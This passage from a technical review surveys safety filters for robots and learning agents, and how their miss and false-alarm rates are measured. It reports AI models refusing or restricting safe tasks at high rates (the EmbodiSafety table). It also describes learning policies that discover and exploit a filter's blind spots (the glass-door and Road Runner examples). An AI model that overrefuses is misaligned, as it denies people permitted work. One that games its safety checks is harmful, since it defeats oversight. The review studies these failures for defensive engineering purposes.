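Users can often supply a sentence more easily than a photograph. The system in *From Words to Safety* (2025) translates a user's instruction into one of several predefined constraint templates, finds the 3D positions of the objects mentioned, and passes the result to a filter that samples possible movements. The user can name new objects, but an instruction that fits no template has no effect on the filter.

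In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) gave the safety constraint directly to the safety critic as a sentence. Their critic uses the internal representation of π<sub>0.5</sub>, a large pretrained model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. In one simulated task, the robot had to move a block without touching objects named in a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". The filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 76 to 46 percent, but the share in which the robot delivered the block fell from 100 to 40 percent. In a table-wiping task, collisions fell from 84 to 72 percent, and the share of dirt wiped fell from 62 to 6 percent.

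Poor vision explains only part of this. With exact object positions instead of images, the filter still allowed collisions in 46 percent of block runs and 48 percent of wiping runs.

The researchers also checked whether the filter responded to the words or avoided every object. In the block task, the robot touched the named object in 26 percent of runs when steered towards it, and an unnamed object in 74 percent. With objects absent from the filter's training, such as a moka pot, the figures were 52 and 60 percent, so the filter barely distinguished named objects from unnamed ones. Building the filter on a broadly trained language model didn't solve the blue-jug problem.

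A filter of this type also treats everything the user doesn't mention as harmless. If the instruction is "avoid the milk box", the robot may knock over the wine bottle.

### Asking a model what looks dangerous

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, could recognise a hazard that no user has named. For example, it has learned from human writing that cloth burns, even if no robot recording shows cloth burning.

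Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested this knowledge with ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark based on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, which was larger. In one ASIMOV-2.0 scenario, a three-year-old has a grandmother's pill in his mouth. The model has to choose the most likely injury from four options, then judge whether a proposed action would reduce the risk.

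The best models of September 2025 identified the injury in 92.3 percent of text scenarios on average. The best score for judging the effect of an action, which is what a filter has to do, was 74 percent. GPT-5 scored 40 percentage points lower at recognising risks in video than in text. The multiple-choice format also helped the models by including "poisoning" among the options, whereas a robot in a kitchen has to identify the danger without a list.

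Gemini 2.5 Pro was also weak on timing. Its estimates of the last moment when someone could have prevented an injury were off by about 0.75 seconds on average, during which a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 7.5 metres. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's newer model can halt a humanoid robot when a person comes near. On a different test, finding key moments in videos, the newer model's average error was 0.96 seconds.

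More recent models miss fewer hazards but raise many false alarms. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, showed models an image and an instruction and asked whether a robot should proceed, refuse, ask a question or take precautions. The table gives results for 1,092 such tasks. A decision counts as fully correct only if the model also identifies the risk and proposes a workable next action.

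| Model | Proceeded despite a needed safeguard | Restricted a safe task | Decision fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.6% | 49.2% | 56.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.5% | 41.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.7% | 1.9% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B with safety training | 7.0% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Safety training on 40,000 examples gave the small Qwen model a much better balance here. But the trained model restricted 72 percent of the safe tasks that showed a sequence of images. The images came from generated videos, so the results may not fully apply to footage from real cameras.

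A model can also recognise a danger in principle but miss it when it happens. Tabbara and colleagues gave eleven models a constraint and an image and asked whether the robot had violated the constraint. The best model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, caught 56 percent of violations, and several caught almost none. The test was hard because disturbing any object from its original position counted as a violation, and a single image may not show that. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports a related gap in six models that control robots themselves, which refused 72 percent of dangerous requests in text but only 18 percent in trials on real robots.

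Large models are also slow. *LEASH* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-6 Astra took about 285 times as long per call as π<sub>0.5</sub>. A model that slow could review a plan to put a towel on the hob, but it couldn't check every movement of the arm.

### Permitting only what is known to be safe

An allow-list lets a robot do only what someone has approved. If the robot may put towels only on a rail or in a basket, the list also rules out leaving one on the hob, even if nobody thought of the fire risk. The ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark includes rules of this kind, such as limits on which objects a robot may handle and where it may move.

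Approval on an allow-list has to come from a judgement about safety. UNISafe resembles an allow-list because it permits only familiar situations, but familiar situations can be dangerous, as the towel on the hob was. Plaut and colleagues' agent is closer to a true allow-list because it acts alone only near states where a mentor chose the same action.

The drawback is that the robot refuses everything its designers forgot to approve. Suppose one household item in ten is missing from the list, and the robot has to clear seven randomly chosen items from a table. It will finish without help only 48 percent of the time (0.9<sup>7</sup>). Adding items helps, but safety often depends on combinations. With 20 kinds of object, 10 places to put them and 5 conditions such as "hot" or "wet", someone has to consider 1,000 combinations. A shorter list that ignores the conditions would let the robot put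 a hot pan wherever it may put a cold one.

Someone or something also has to recognise whether an action is on the list. A simple position check can keep an arm inside a permitted area, but "handle only objects that weigh less than 10 kilograms" requires judging weight by sight. When Jindal and colleagues gave models physical rules and asked them to point to objects that complied, the models broke the rules in 39 to 75 percent of cases. For the two models with published breakdowns, rules about the robot's own gripper caused the most errors or tied for the most, and a model can't work out what a particular machine can hold from general knowledge of household dangers.

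### Irreversibility as a general warning sign

Fires, broken vases and crushed fingers have little in common except that they are hard to undo. A filter could therefore do without a list of harms and check whether the system can return to its earlier state after an action. This test requires a model that predicts an action's consequences, but no labelled failures.

A rule against irreversible changes would forbid much ordinary work. A robot that cooks, for example, has to crack eggs and cut bread. To permit this and still forbid breaking a vase, the designer has to specify which irreversible changes matter, which means restoring much of the original list of catastrophes. Some physically reversible actions also cause serious harm. A robot that blocks a fire exit can move away later, but that doesn't help the people who needed to leave while it was there.

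The filter can also miss delayed harm. Laying a towel on a cold hob is reversible, because the robot can pick it up again. The irreversible change comes when someone lights the burner, and a model that has never encountered fire can't predict that change. Because the filter checks only the robot's own actions, it also wouldn't respond if the robot ignored a towel that someone else had left there.

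Cui and colleagues use irreversibility to help decide whether a robot or a person should deal with a failure. In their benchmark, a robot may recover by itself only if it has caused no irreversible harm and has a workable remedy. Otherwise, it should call a person. Claude Opus 5.5 judged recoverability correctly in 58 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 55 percent. A larger Qwen model scored 61 percent but chose to recover by itself in 85 percent of the cases that required a person.

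## What blocking safe actions costs

An overcautious filter can leave a task unfinished, as SQRL's critic did with most block lifts at its stricter threshold. A filter that avoids unfamiliar states can also stall a robot. Even a filter that refuses few actions can hold a robot at the safety boundary while control switches rapidly between the task policy and the backup policy.

The people using the robot may then turn the filter off. None of the experiments described so far measured how often this happens. Suppose a filter misses 2 percent of unsafe actions and its users turn it off a tenth of the time. If unsafe actions are equally common whether the filter is on or off, 11.8 percent of them get through. A filter that misses 5 percent but is never turned off would be safer.

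### The least restrictive filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* defines the ideal with two conditions. Let φ(*s*, *a*) be the action that the system carries out when the task policy proposes *a* in state *s*. In every state of the maximal safe set:

- φ(*s*, *a*) is safe, whatever *a* is.
- If *a* is safe, φ(*s*, *a*) = *a*.

Such a filter has no misses and no false alarms. It lets the car hold its speed of 10 metres per second when the wall is 12 metres away, and overrides the same action at 10.5 metres. The definition does not specify which safe action the filter substitutes.

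Real filters also block safe actions. Sometimes the threshold is too strict, and engineers can relax it. But a filter may also lack the information to tell safe actions from unsafe ones, and then it can block fewer safe actions only by letting more unsafe ones through.

### Counting the refusals an encoder forces

An encoder can give a safe situation and an unsafe one the same latent. If a filter that receives only the latent refuses an action in the unsafe situation, it also refuses it in the safe one. Mootz and colleagues found a way to measure this from recorded actions labelled safe or unsafe.

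Two recorded latents are almost never exactly equal, so they group similar latents and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe action. Here is an invented example:

| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 15 |
| **Total** | **100** | **20** |

Cells B, C and D each contain unsafe actions, and together they hold 50 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 50 percent. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse all three cells to block the 20 unsafe actions, which means refusing those 50 safe actions too. It can accept the remaining safe actions because they are all in A. The same argument works for any table of counts, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions such a filter can refuse without missing an unsafe action in the data.

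The filter refuses every action in B because one of them is unsafe. If the filter may miss one unsafe action in 20, it can accept B, and its refusal rate falls from 50 to 20 percent. A better encoder could achieve a similar reduction without missing the unsafe action, by moving it into a cell with fewer safe actions.

### Three encoders in a maze

Mootz and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation where a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze. In each run, they put a block in a random place, where it appears in the camera images but not in the measurements of the ball's position and speed. The filter checks five pushes at a time, and if it rejects them, the ball brakes. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that follows.

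They compared three sources of information for the filter: the latent of the planner's world model, which was trained without safety labels; the latent of a world model that also learned to predict the labels; and a separate encoder trained only on the labels. They kept the planner the same and used conformal calibration to set each filter's threshold for a miss rate of 2 percent.

| Filter's information | Overlap | Unsafe actions accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
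|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| World model trained with labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

The goals column comes from runs with the planner, and the other columns come from recorded random actions. Without a filter, the planner reached 72 percent of the goals, but 37 percent of all runs ended against a wall and 11 percent against the block. The filter with the separate encoder cut wall and block contacts to 6 and 1 percent without reducing the number of goals reached. The filter that used the planner's latent cut them to 1 and 3 percent, slightly fewer in total, but it stopped the planner short of the goal in 61 percent of runs where the goal was reachable.

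The filter with the planner's latent met its overall guarantee while accepting 15 percent of the hazards caused by the block. To find out why, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was unsafe in one scene and safe in the other. This filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. It did not respond to the block's position, and its average looked good because it caught nearly all the other hazards. The filter with the separate encoder judged both scenes correctly in 86 percent of the pairs.

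The overlap is a strict minimum for the refusal rate only when a filter makes one decision per cell. The filters in the test used trained classifiers, which can separate actions within a cell, so the planner's latent could have an overlap of 96 percent but a refusal rate of 30 percent. Refusals also depend on how well the classifier has learned. A classifier given the block's exact position refused 26 percent of safe actions, more than the one with the separate encoder. The overlap also depends on cell size. With finer or coarser cells, the separate encoder's overlap ranged from 37 to 54 percent, though it was always the lowest of the three.

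These results come from one simulated maze and one type of world model, with a single training run for each of the two latents. Refusing an action was always safe because braking reliably stopped the ball, but refusal wouldn't always be safe for a walking robot. The calibration used random actions, so the 2 percent bound doesn't strictly cover the actions a planner proposes.

### Proposed and executed actions

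The maze planner had finished training, but an agent that is still learning faces another problem because the filter changes the outcomes of its choices. Suppose the car is 10.5 metres from the wall and the task policy proposes holding speed, but the filter brakes instead and the car stops safely. Should the agent record the stop as the result of holding speed or of braking?

A safety critic has to learn from the executed action. If the proposed action, "hold speed", were recorded instead, the critic would learn that holding speed at 10.5 metres is harmless. Its risk score would fall until the filter accepted the action, and the car would crash.

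For the task policy, Thananjeyan and colleagues did the opposite and recorded the proposed action. If the policy learned only that braking leads to a stop, it could not learn that proposing to hold speed also leads to a stop, and it might keep proposing to hold speed. Recovery RL therefore stores each step twice, once with the proposed action for the task policy and once with the executed action for the critic and the recovery policy. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely lifted the block in their simulated task.

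Training the task policy on executed actions also has an advantage, since the reward then goes to the action that earned it. But Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that some learning algorithms require actions from the agent's current policy, and the executed action didn't come from it. They compared four kinds of training record on a simulated quadrotor, averaging over five algorithms with ten runs each. Recording the proposed action and subtracting a penalty for each intervention gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions.

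Learning from executed actions helped only when the filter replaced a proposed action with the nearest safe one, and it hurt when the filter substituted a random safe action. This is probably because the nearest safe action resembles the proposal, so its outcome is also evidence about the proposal.

The task policy's critic should learn from executed actions if the agent passes every proposal through the filter before the critic scores it, because the critic then scores only the kind of action it learned from. Problems arise when a critic learns from executed actions but has to score raw proposals. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* avoids choosing between executed and proposed actions by training the task policy on short simulated runs and ignoring everything after the first unsafe step.

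If a safety critic trained on executed actions blocks a safe action, the robot never carries that action out, so no data arrives to correct the mistake and the false alarm can last indefinitely. Imagined runs can supply the missing data, as in LatentCBF.

### When different proposals have the same result

With the wall 18 metres away, the predictive safety filter from the earlier example cut an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared to 2.5. It would also cut 2.8 or 4 to 2.5, so all three proposals lead to the same motion and the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. If the best acceleration is 1, an agent that proposes 3 gets no more reward when it tries 2.8, so the reward doesn't indicate that it should go lower.

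Passing the proposal through the filter before scoring it doesn't help, because a small change to the proposal leaves the executed action at 2.5. The usual remedy, as in *Safety Filtering While Training*, is to subtract a penalty from the reward equal to a weight *w* times the square of the correction. The penalty is 0.25*w* for a proposal of 3 and 0.09*w* for a proposal of 2.8, so the agent gets a higher reward for proposing actions closer to the safe range.

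Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways of training with such a filter: treating it as part of the environment, and building it into the policy so that the learning signal passes through the correction. They proved that both can achieve the same best result. For one common class of algorithms, which choose actions at random and estimate only the value of states, the individual updates are also identical.

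The difference appears with algorithms that always choose the same action in a given state. In four simulated tasks, treating the filter as part of the environment often worked better at first. Markgraf and colleagues explain that an imperfect critic is never completely flat, so it still gives the agent some direction. A signal that passes through the correction always loses that information. Once they added penalties or similar remedies, building the filter into the policy worked as well or better in every task, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a filter of this kind with a learned safety critic.

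Penalties can also reduce performance. They made one algorithm slightly worse in a navigation task where the best route passes close to obstacles, and large penalties made performance much worse in a pendulum task.

### Blending instead of switching

Hard switching to a backup policy causes an extreme form of aliasing, since every refused proposal has the same result. The weighted average that Cao and colleagues use instead reduces the problem. Their system, AutoSafe, executes

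*a* = (1 − λ) *a*<sub>task</sub> + λ *a*<sub>backup</sub>.

The backup's weight λ depends on the safety margin Δ, which they scale from 1 (clearly safe) to 0 (at the boundary):

λ = (e<sup>*p*(1−Δ)</sup> − 1) / (e<sup>*p*</sup> − 1).

The number *p* sets how late the backup steps in. With half the margin left, the backup's weight is 38 percent if *p* is 1 and 8 percent if *p* is 5. The agent learns *p* along with its policy.

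If λ is 0.4, raising the proposed action by 1 raises the executed action by 0.6, so the agent can observe the effect of changing its proposal. The random variation in its actions also shrinks to 60 percent of its original size, so the agent explores more cautiously near the boundary.

The average of two safe actions can be unsafe. For example, steering left or right might avoid a post that the average would hit. When the monitor detects an imminent violation, AutoSafe gives the backup full weight, and the agent again gets no feedback on its proposal.

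Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with hard switching in four simulated tasks, with five runs each.

| Task | Reward, switching | Reward, blending | Violations, switching | Violations, blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 385 | 478 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulating blood glucose | −124 | −131 | 0 | 0 |
| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 18 | 741 | 50 | 0 |
| Steering a four-legged robot | 1,881 | 2,015 | 0.2 | 0 |

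The difference between blending and switching was very large for the quadrotor, where blending did better. For the four-legged robot, the difference in reward was well within the variation between runs. Switching did slightly better at regulating glucose.

Another experiment suggests that conflict between the goals of the backup and task policies causes more trouble than the mere presence of a filter. The backup policy always steered a cart towards the centre of its track, while the task policy had to hold it at the centre or 10 or 20 centimetres away. When the target was off centre, the number of interventions under hard switching fell at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps, and the errors of the task policy's critic rose sharply. With blending, the agent kept reducing its reliance on the backup. However, AutoSafe needs a backup controller that engineers design from a model of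 the machine, and a poor model can limit both exploration and performance.

### Learning under a perfect filter

Hsu and colleagues showed that a perfect filter still allows the best performance compatible with safety. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that an agent can also learn to achieve that performance with the filter in place. The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. In that environment, the car can't hit the wall, because "accelerate" has the effect of a safe action whenever accelerating would be unsafe.

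The core of the proof compares the best policy in this filtered environment with the best safe policy in the real one:

1. Any policy that runs through the filter behaves safely, so it can't earn more than the best safe policy.
2. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions. The filter leaves them unchanged, so this policy earns just as much in the filtered environment.

The two best rewards are therefore equal. A perfect filter that never changes also leaves the agent an ordinary learning problem, so an algorithm that would normally find the best policy still does. The filter must stay in place after training, because the policy may have learned to propose unsafe actions that the filter always corrected.

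False alarms invalidate step 2, because the filter may refuse an action that the best safe policy needs. Missed unsafe actions invalidate step 1. The theorem also requires a fixed filter, so it doesn't apply to Recovery RL, whose critic keeps learning. It concerns only the final result, so action aliasing can still slow learning.

The paper's experiments used two imperfect filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and drive fast around a circle inside a square wall in the other. One filter relied on a learned safety critic. The other checked each action by simulating the backup policy, as in model predictive shielding. Over five training runs per task, there were no violations with the simulating filter. There were some with the critic, but fewer than with either of two methods that had no filter.

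With both filters, the agent's final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods. In the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter learned fastest and ended with the highest reward, probably because it wasted less time on crashes. Stopping is always safe for this car, so the simulating filter could easily confirm an escape.

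## Estimating how often a filter misses a rare catastrophe

A filter that misses nothing in a test may still have a miss rate above zero, because the test may have been too short to reveal a miss. Conformal calibration limits the miss rate by adjusting the filter's threshold. If engineers have already fixed the threshold, they can count misses in new tests and calculate how high the true rate could be.

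### What a clean record proves

A trial is hazardous if the task policy proposes an unsafe action in it. If a filter has miss rate *p* on hazardous trials, the probability that it has no misses in *n* independent hazardous trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This probability falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the miss rate after *n* trials with no misses is about 3/*n*. With 300 trials, the bound is about 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no misses, and a single miss in that many trials raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000.

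Ordinary operation produces hazardous trials slowly. If the task policy proposes an unsafe action once in 1,000 steps, 30,000 hazardous trials take 30 million steps, or about 35 days at ten decisions a second. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the 3/*n* rule, its car would have to drive 300 million miles without a crash for the company to be 95 percent confident that deploying it was worthwhile.

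Low miss rates matter because the risk accumulates with each hazardous proposal. If a filter misses 2 percent of hazardous proposals, the chance of at least one miss in 50 independent proposals is 64 percent (1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>). At a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, it takes about 10,000 proposals to reach the same chance.

### Importance sampling

Engineers can save time by testing dangerous situations more often than they normally occur and then correcting for the difference. Let *p*(*x*) be the frequency of situation *x* in normal use and *q*(*x*) its frequency in the test. Each miss in situation *x* then counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a miss.

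Suppose one trip in 1,000 is icy, and the filter misses a danger on one icy trip in ten but never on a dry road. That is one miss per 10,000 trips. If the engineers make half of 1,000 test trips on ice, they should see about 50 misses. Each counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a miss, so the 50 add up to 0.1 misses in 1,000 trips, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary driving would take about 500,000 trips to produce 50 misses.

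The method goes wrong when the test rarely includes a hazard. Suppose fog is as common and as dangerous as ice, so the true rate is 2 in 10,000, but only one test trip in 100,000 is foggy. About 999 in 1,000 such tests would include no miss in fog and give half the true rate. The remaining test would include one miss in fog, which the method would count as 100 misses, giving a rate of about 10 percent. The average over all tests is correct, but almost every test underestimates the rate.

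Uesato and colleagues prove that, when outcomes are partly random, the most precise estimate comes from sampling each situation in proportion to its normal frequency times the square root of its failure probability. If one situation is 100 times as likely as another to end in failure, its normal frequency should therefore be multiplied by a factor 10 times as large. Engineers don't know these probabilities in advance, so they have to start from a guess. A poor guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every situation that can cause a failure has some chance of appearing in the test.

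### Splitting a rare event into likelier stages

A simulated car might hit an obstacle once in 10,000 drives but come fairly close much more often. Subset simulation, a standard method in reliability engineering, uses the close calls to reach the collisions:

1. Simulate 1,000 drives with random disturbances, and record the smallest gap between the car and an obstacle in each.
2. Keep the 100 drives with the smallest gaps. If the largest of these gaps is 3 metres, about one drive in ten comes within 3 metres.
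3. Make small random changes to the disturbances in these drives, undoing any change that widens the gap beyond 3 metres, until there are 1,000 drives again.
4. Keep the closest 100 of the new drives, and continue until the gap reaches zero.

If this takes four stages and one in ten drives passes each stage, the probability of a collision is 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 10,000. The estimate takes about 4,000 simulated drives, while plain simulation would need a million to produce 100 collisions.

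The new drives are variations on the old ones, so they can all end up near the same kind of failure. If the drives closest to failure in the first stage all involve parked cars, later stages may never include a pedestrian. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) address this in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* by choosing stages that preserve samples in several directions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adds that too few samples in any stage can make the result very inaccurate.

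The engineers also have to measure the right quantity. According to *SCARCE* (2026), the product of the stage probabilities equals the failure probability only if the last stage is the failure itself. The stages should be based on the gap rather than the filter's own danger score. A miss is an unsafe action with a low score, so stages of rising scores would lead away from the misses.

### Searching for the most likely failure

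Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to make a system fail in simulation. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), a learning program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next step. The simulator applies it, lets the system under test react, and returns the probability of the disturbance and whether a failure has happened. The program earns reward for failures and for likely disturbances, so it learns to find the most likely path to a failure.

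For example, a car might hit a pedestrian who sprints into the road, which happens once in 100,000 drives. It might also hit one who stumbles (1 in 100) during a brief sensor fault (1 in 50). If the stumble and the fault are independent, they occur together in 1 in 5,000 drives, so the search should favour the second path.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. They searched for the most likely near-collisions between two or three aircraft. They also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor and searched for encounters in which only the new system failed. The same comparison could show where an updated safety filter is worse than the old one.

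A search of this kind can find examples of failure, but it doesn't measure the failure rate, since many other paths may also end in failure. Lee and colleagues note that such methods generally can't prove that no failure exists, so a search that finds nothing doesn't give a bound like 3/*n*.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the search tends to find unavoidable failures and to keep finding the same types. If an oncoming car swerves into the lane at the last moment, no filter could prevent the crash, so the crash is little evidence of what the filter misses. When they built knowledge of driving into the search, it found a larger and more varied set of failures.

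### Learning from weaker agents

Splitting needs a score that shows how close a run came to failure, but some tests record only whether the agent failed. For such cases, Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on the failures of earlier versions of an agent to predict which starting situations are dangerous, then concentrated their tests on those. They used earlier versions because a half-trained agent fails often and may fail in the same situations as the finished one.

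The prediction doesn't have to be accurate in absolute terms. If the earlier versions failed 100 times as often as the finished agent in every situation, the network might rate every situation 100 times too dangerous, but it would still rank them correctly, and the importance weights would cancel the error.

They tested two kinds of simulated agent without safety filters. One drove a car on randomly generated tracks, and the other kept a humanoid standing, starting from random poses. To find a failure, they drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, ran the agent on the one the network rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed. They estimated the failure rate with importance sampling. The first two rows of the table give medians over five agents, and the last two give the number of runs needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95 percent probability.

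| Task | Random testing | With failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find a crash, car | 1,000 runs | 5 runs |
| Find a fall, humanoid | 110,000 runs | 33 runs |
| Estimate crash rate, car | 11,000 runs | 750 runs |
| Estimate fall rate, humanoid | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs |

The humanoid had trained for fewer than 300,000 runs, so random testing could take longer than training. Random testing took about 77 hours to find one fall, while the predictor took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training.

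The method saved less time in estimating a failure rate than in finding a single failure, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, not just the easiest one to find. The method also assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If training removes all the old weaknesses and leaves a new one, the predictor concentrates the tests on the wrong situations. Simply replaying the situations that had caused failures in training found no failures for one of the humanoids, although that humanoid did fail in other situations. As a precaution, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

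### Checking a learned safe set

A safety critic divides states into those it accepts and those it rejects, and engineers can test the accepted region directly. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw *N* random states from this region, simulate the learned backup policy from each, and count the *k* runs that end in failure. The largest plausible share of unsafe states, ε, then solves

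Σ<sub>*i* = 0 to *k*</sub> C(*N*, *i*) ε<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − ε)<sup>*N*−*i*</sup> = β,

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the *N* states and β is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With *k* = 0 and β = 0.05, the solution is again about 3/*N*. Lin and Bansal also prove that conformal prediction gives the same bound.

A test of the method used three simulated cars that had to avoid each other, a system with nine state variables. In one region, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, so with 90 percent confidence at least 99.979 percent of the region was safe. An earlier version of the method could certify only regions with no observed failures. Tolerating a few failures lowered the guaranteed safe share from 99.999 to 99.974 percent but enlarged the certified region by about 45 percent.

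These percentages are shares of the accepted states, not of the unsafe ones, so they are not miss rates. Suppose a filter accepts 900,000 of a million states and 90 of those are unsafe, so 99.99 percent of the accepted region is safe. The filter misses 0.1 percent of the unsafe states if the million include 90,000 of them, but 10 percent if they include only 900.

Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, certify a cautious region in advance and extend it while the system runs. When a drone leaves the region, their program samples states around the nearest point on the region's boundary and simulates the learned policy from each. If a run fails, the program shrinks the sampled area to exclude the state where that run started and tries again with new samples. The learned policy flies the drone inside certified areas, and a planner takes over elsewhere. In simulated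 races, this improved the rate of safe overtaking.

The certificate applies to states drawn from the same distribution as the samples, so a task policy that steers towards the few unsafe states in the region could fail far more often than the certificate implies. Wang and colleagues point out that bounds of this type cover a distribution of runs and do not necessarily cover the worst one. They also treat the critic and its backup policy as a pair, since the simulations test both together.

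### Why a miss rate belongs to a filter and a policy

The miss rate depends on which unsafe actions the task policy proposes. For example, a filter might always stop a car from driving into walls but never detect glass doors. If 98 of a policy's 100 unsafe proposals involve walls and two involve glass doors, the miss rate is 2 percent. If there is a reward behind both, the policy learns to stop trying the walls, because it never gets through, but it does get the reward behind the doors. If 90 of its next 100 unsafe proposals involve doors, the miss rate is 90 percent, although the filter hasn't changed. The Road Runner agent found its Blocker's weakness in much the same way.

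A bound from 30,000 clean trials with the first policy therefore cannot be relied on for the second. Repeating the test after each of 1,000 policy updates would take 30 million hazardous trials. Testing against a policy trained to get past the filter would be more informative than testing only against a cooperative one, but it might still miss a weakness that a later policy exploits.

An agent's failure rate can also change during training even when there is no filter for it to exploit. Uesato and colleagues measured 50 successive versions of a humanoid agent and found that reliability rose and fell.

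Even without further learning, a system can favour unsafe actions that its filter fails to catch. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes FOCAL, which learns a policy and a safety critic from recorded data. At each step, FOCAL generates 16 possible actions, discards those the critic rates as unsafe, and carries out the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. Suppose each action independently has a 2 percent chance of being unsafe but accepted, and such actions always have the highest predicted reward. FOCAL would then carry out an unsafe action on about 28 percent of steps (1 − 0.98<sup>16</sup>).

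Choosing from more actions did not have this effect in their experiments. Increasing the number of candidate actions from 1 to 64 lowered the cost of violations in two walking and hopping tasks, and three other tasks had no recorded costs with any number of candidates. Selection becomes dangerous when the actions the critic misjudges are also the most rewarding, which may not have been the case in these tasks.

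### Error rates measured in 2026

Keswani and colleagues also measured how often FOCAL's critic was wrong about the actions the system carried out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* compares a critic for a simulated four-legged robot with SafeFall, an earlier method for predicting falls. Both papers treat "safe" as the positive label, so they call a miss a false positive, but the table uses the terms defined earlier.

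| Predictor | Test | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL's critic | Drone moving forward | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| FOCAL's critic | Car circling | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| FOCAL's critic | Four-legged robot circling | 22.1% | 31.2% |
| Receding-horizon critic | Flat ground | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| Receding-horizon critic | Uneven ground | 17.6% | 6.1% |
| SafeFall predictor | Flat ground | 16.8% | 1.6% |
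| SafeFall predictor | Uneven ground | 24.8% | 1.3% |

FOCAL's rates probably overstate how often the critic itself misses an unsafe action. Keswani and colleagues counted a step as unsafe if any violation followed later in the run, so a safe action counts as a miss if the policy makes a mistake 100 steps later. The rates also cover only executed actions, so they leave out cases where the critic rejects an unsafe candidate and another candidate passes.

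FOCAL met the benchmark's safety limit on every task, including the drone task, because that limit applies to the average cost of violations per run and allows some violations. Two other tasks had no violations in 20,000 steps, so the miss rate was undefined. Those steps came from about 20 runs, and observing no violations in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 percent of runs having violations.

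The receding-horizon critic learns from every step to predict whether the robot will fall within a set number of further steps, whereas SafeFall's training labels only the last tenth of a second before a fall as unsafe. On flat ground, the critic missed about half as many falls as SafeFall but raised more than four times as many false alarms, so setting SafeFall's threshold to raise alarms more readily might have achieved some of the same reduction in misses. The critic also warned of falls on flat ground earlier, an average of 30 steps (0.6 seconds) ahead, compared with 12 steps for SafeFall. Its miss rate more than doubled on uneven ground, which it had not been trained on.

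The fall-prediction figures need some caution because they are inconsistent. The error rates in the table imply that both predictors were right in more than 70 percent of cases, but the paper reports accuracies of 55 to 62 percent. Even if the lowest miss rate in the table, 8 percent, is correct, a predictor facing 50 independent hazardous cases would have a 98 percent chance of missing at least one.

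## Safety filters for language-model agents

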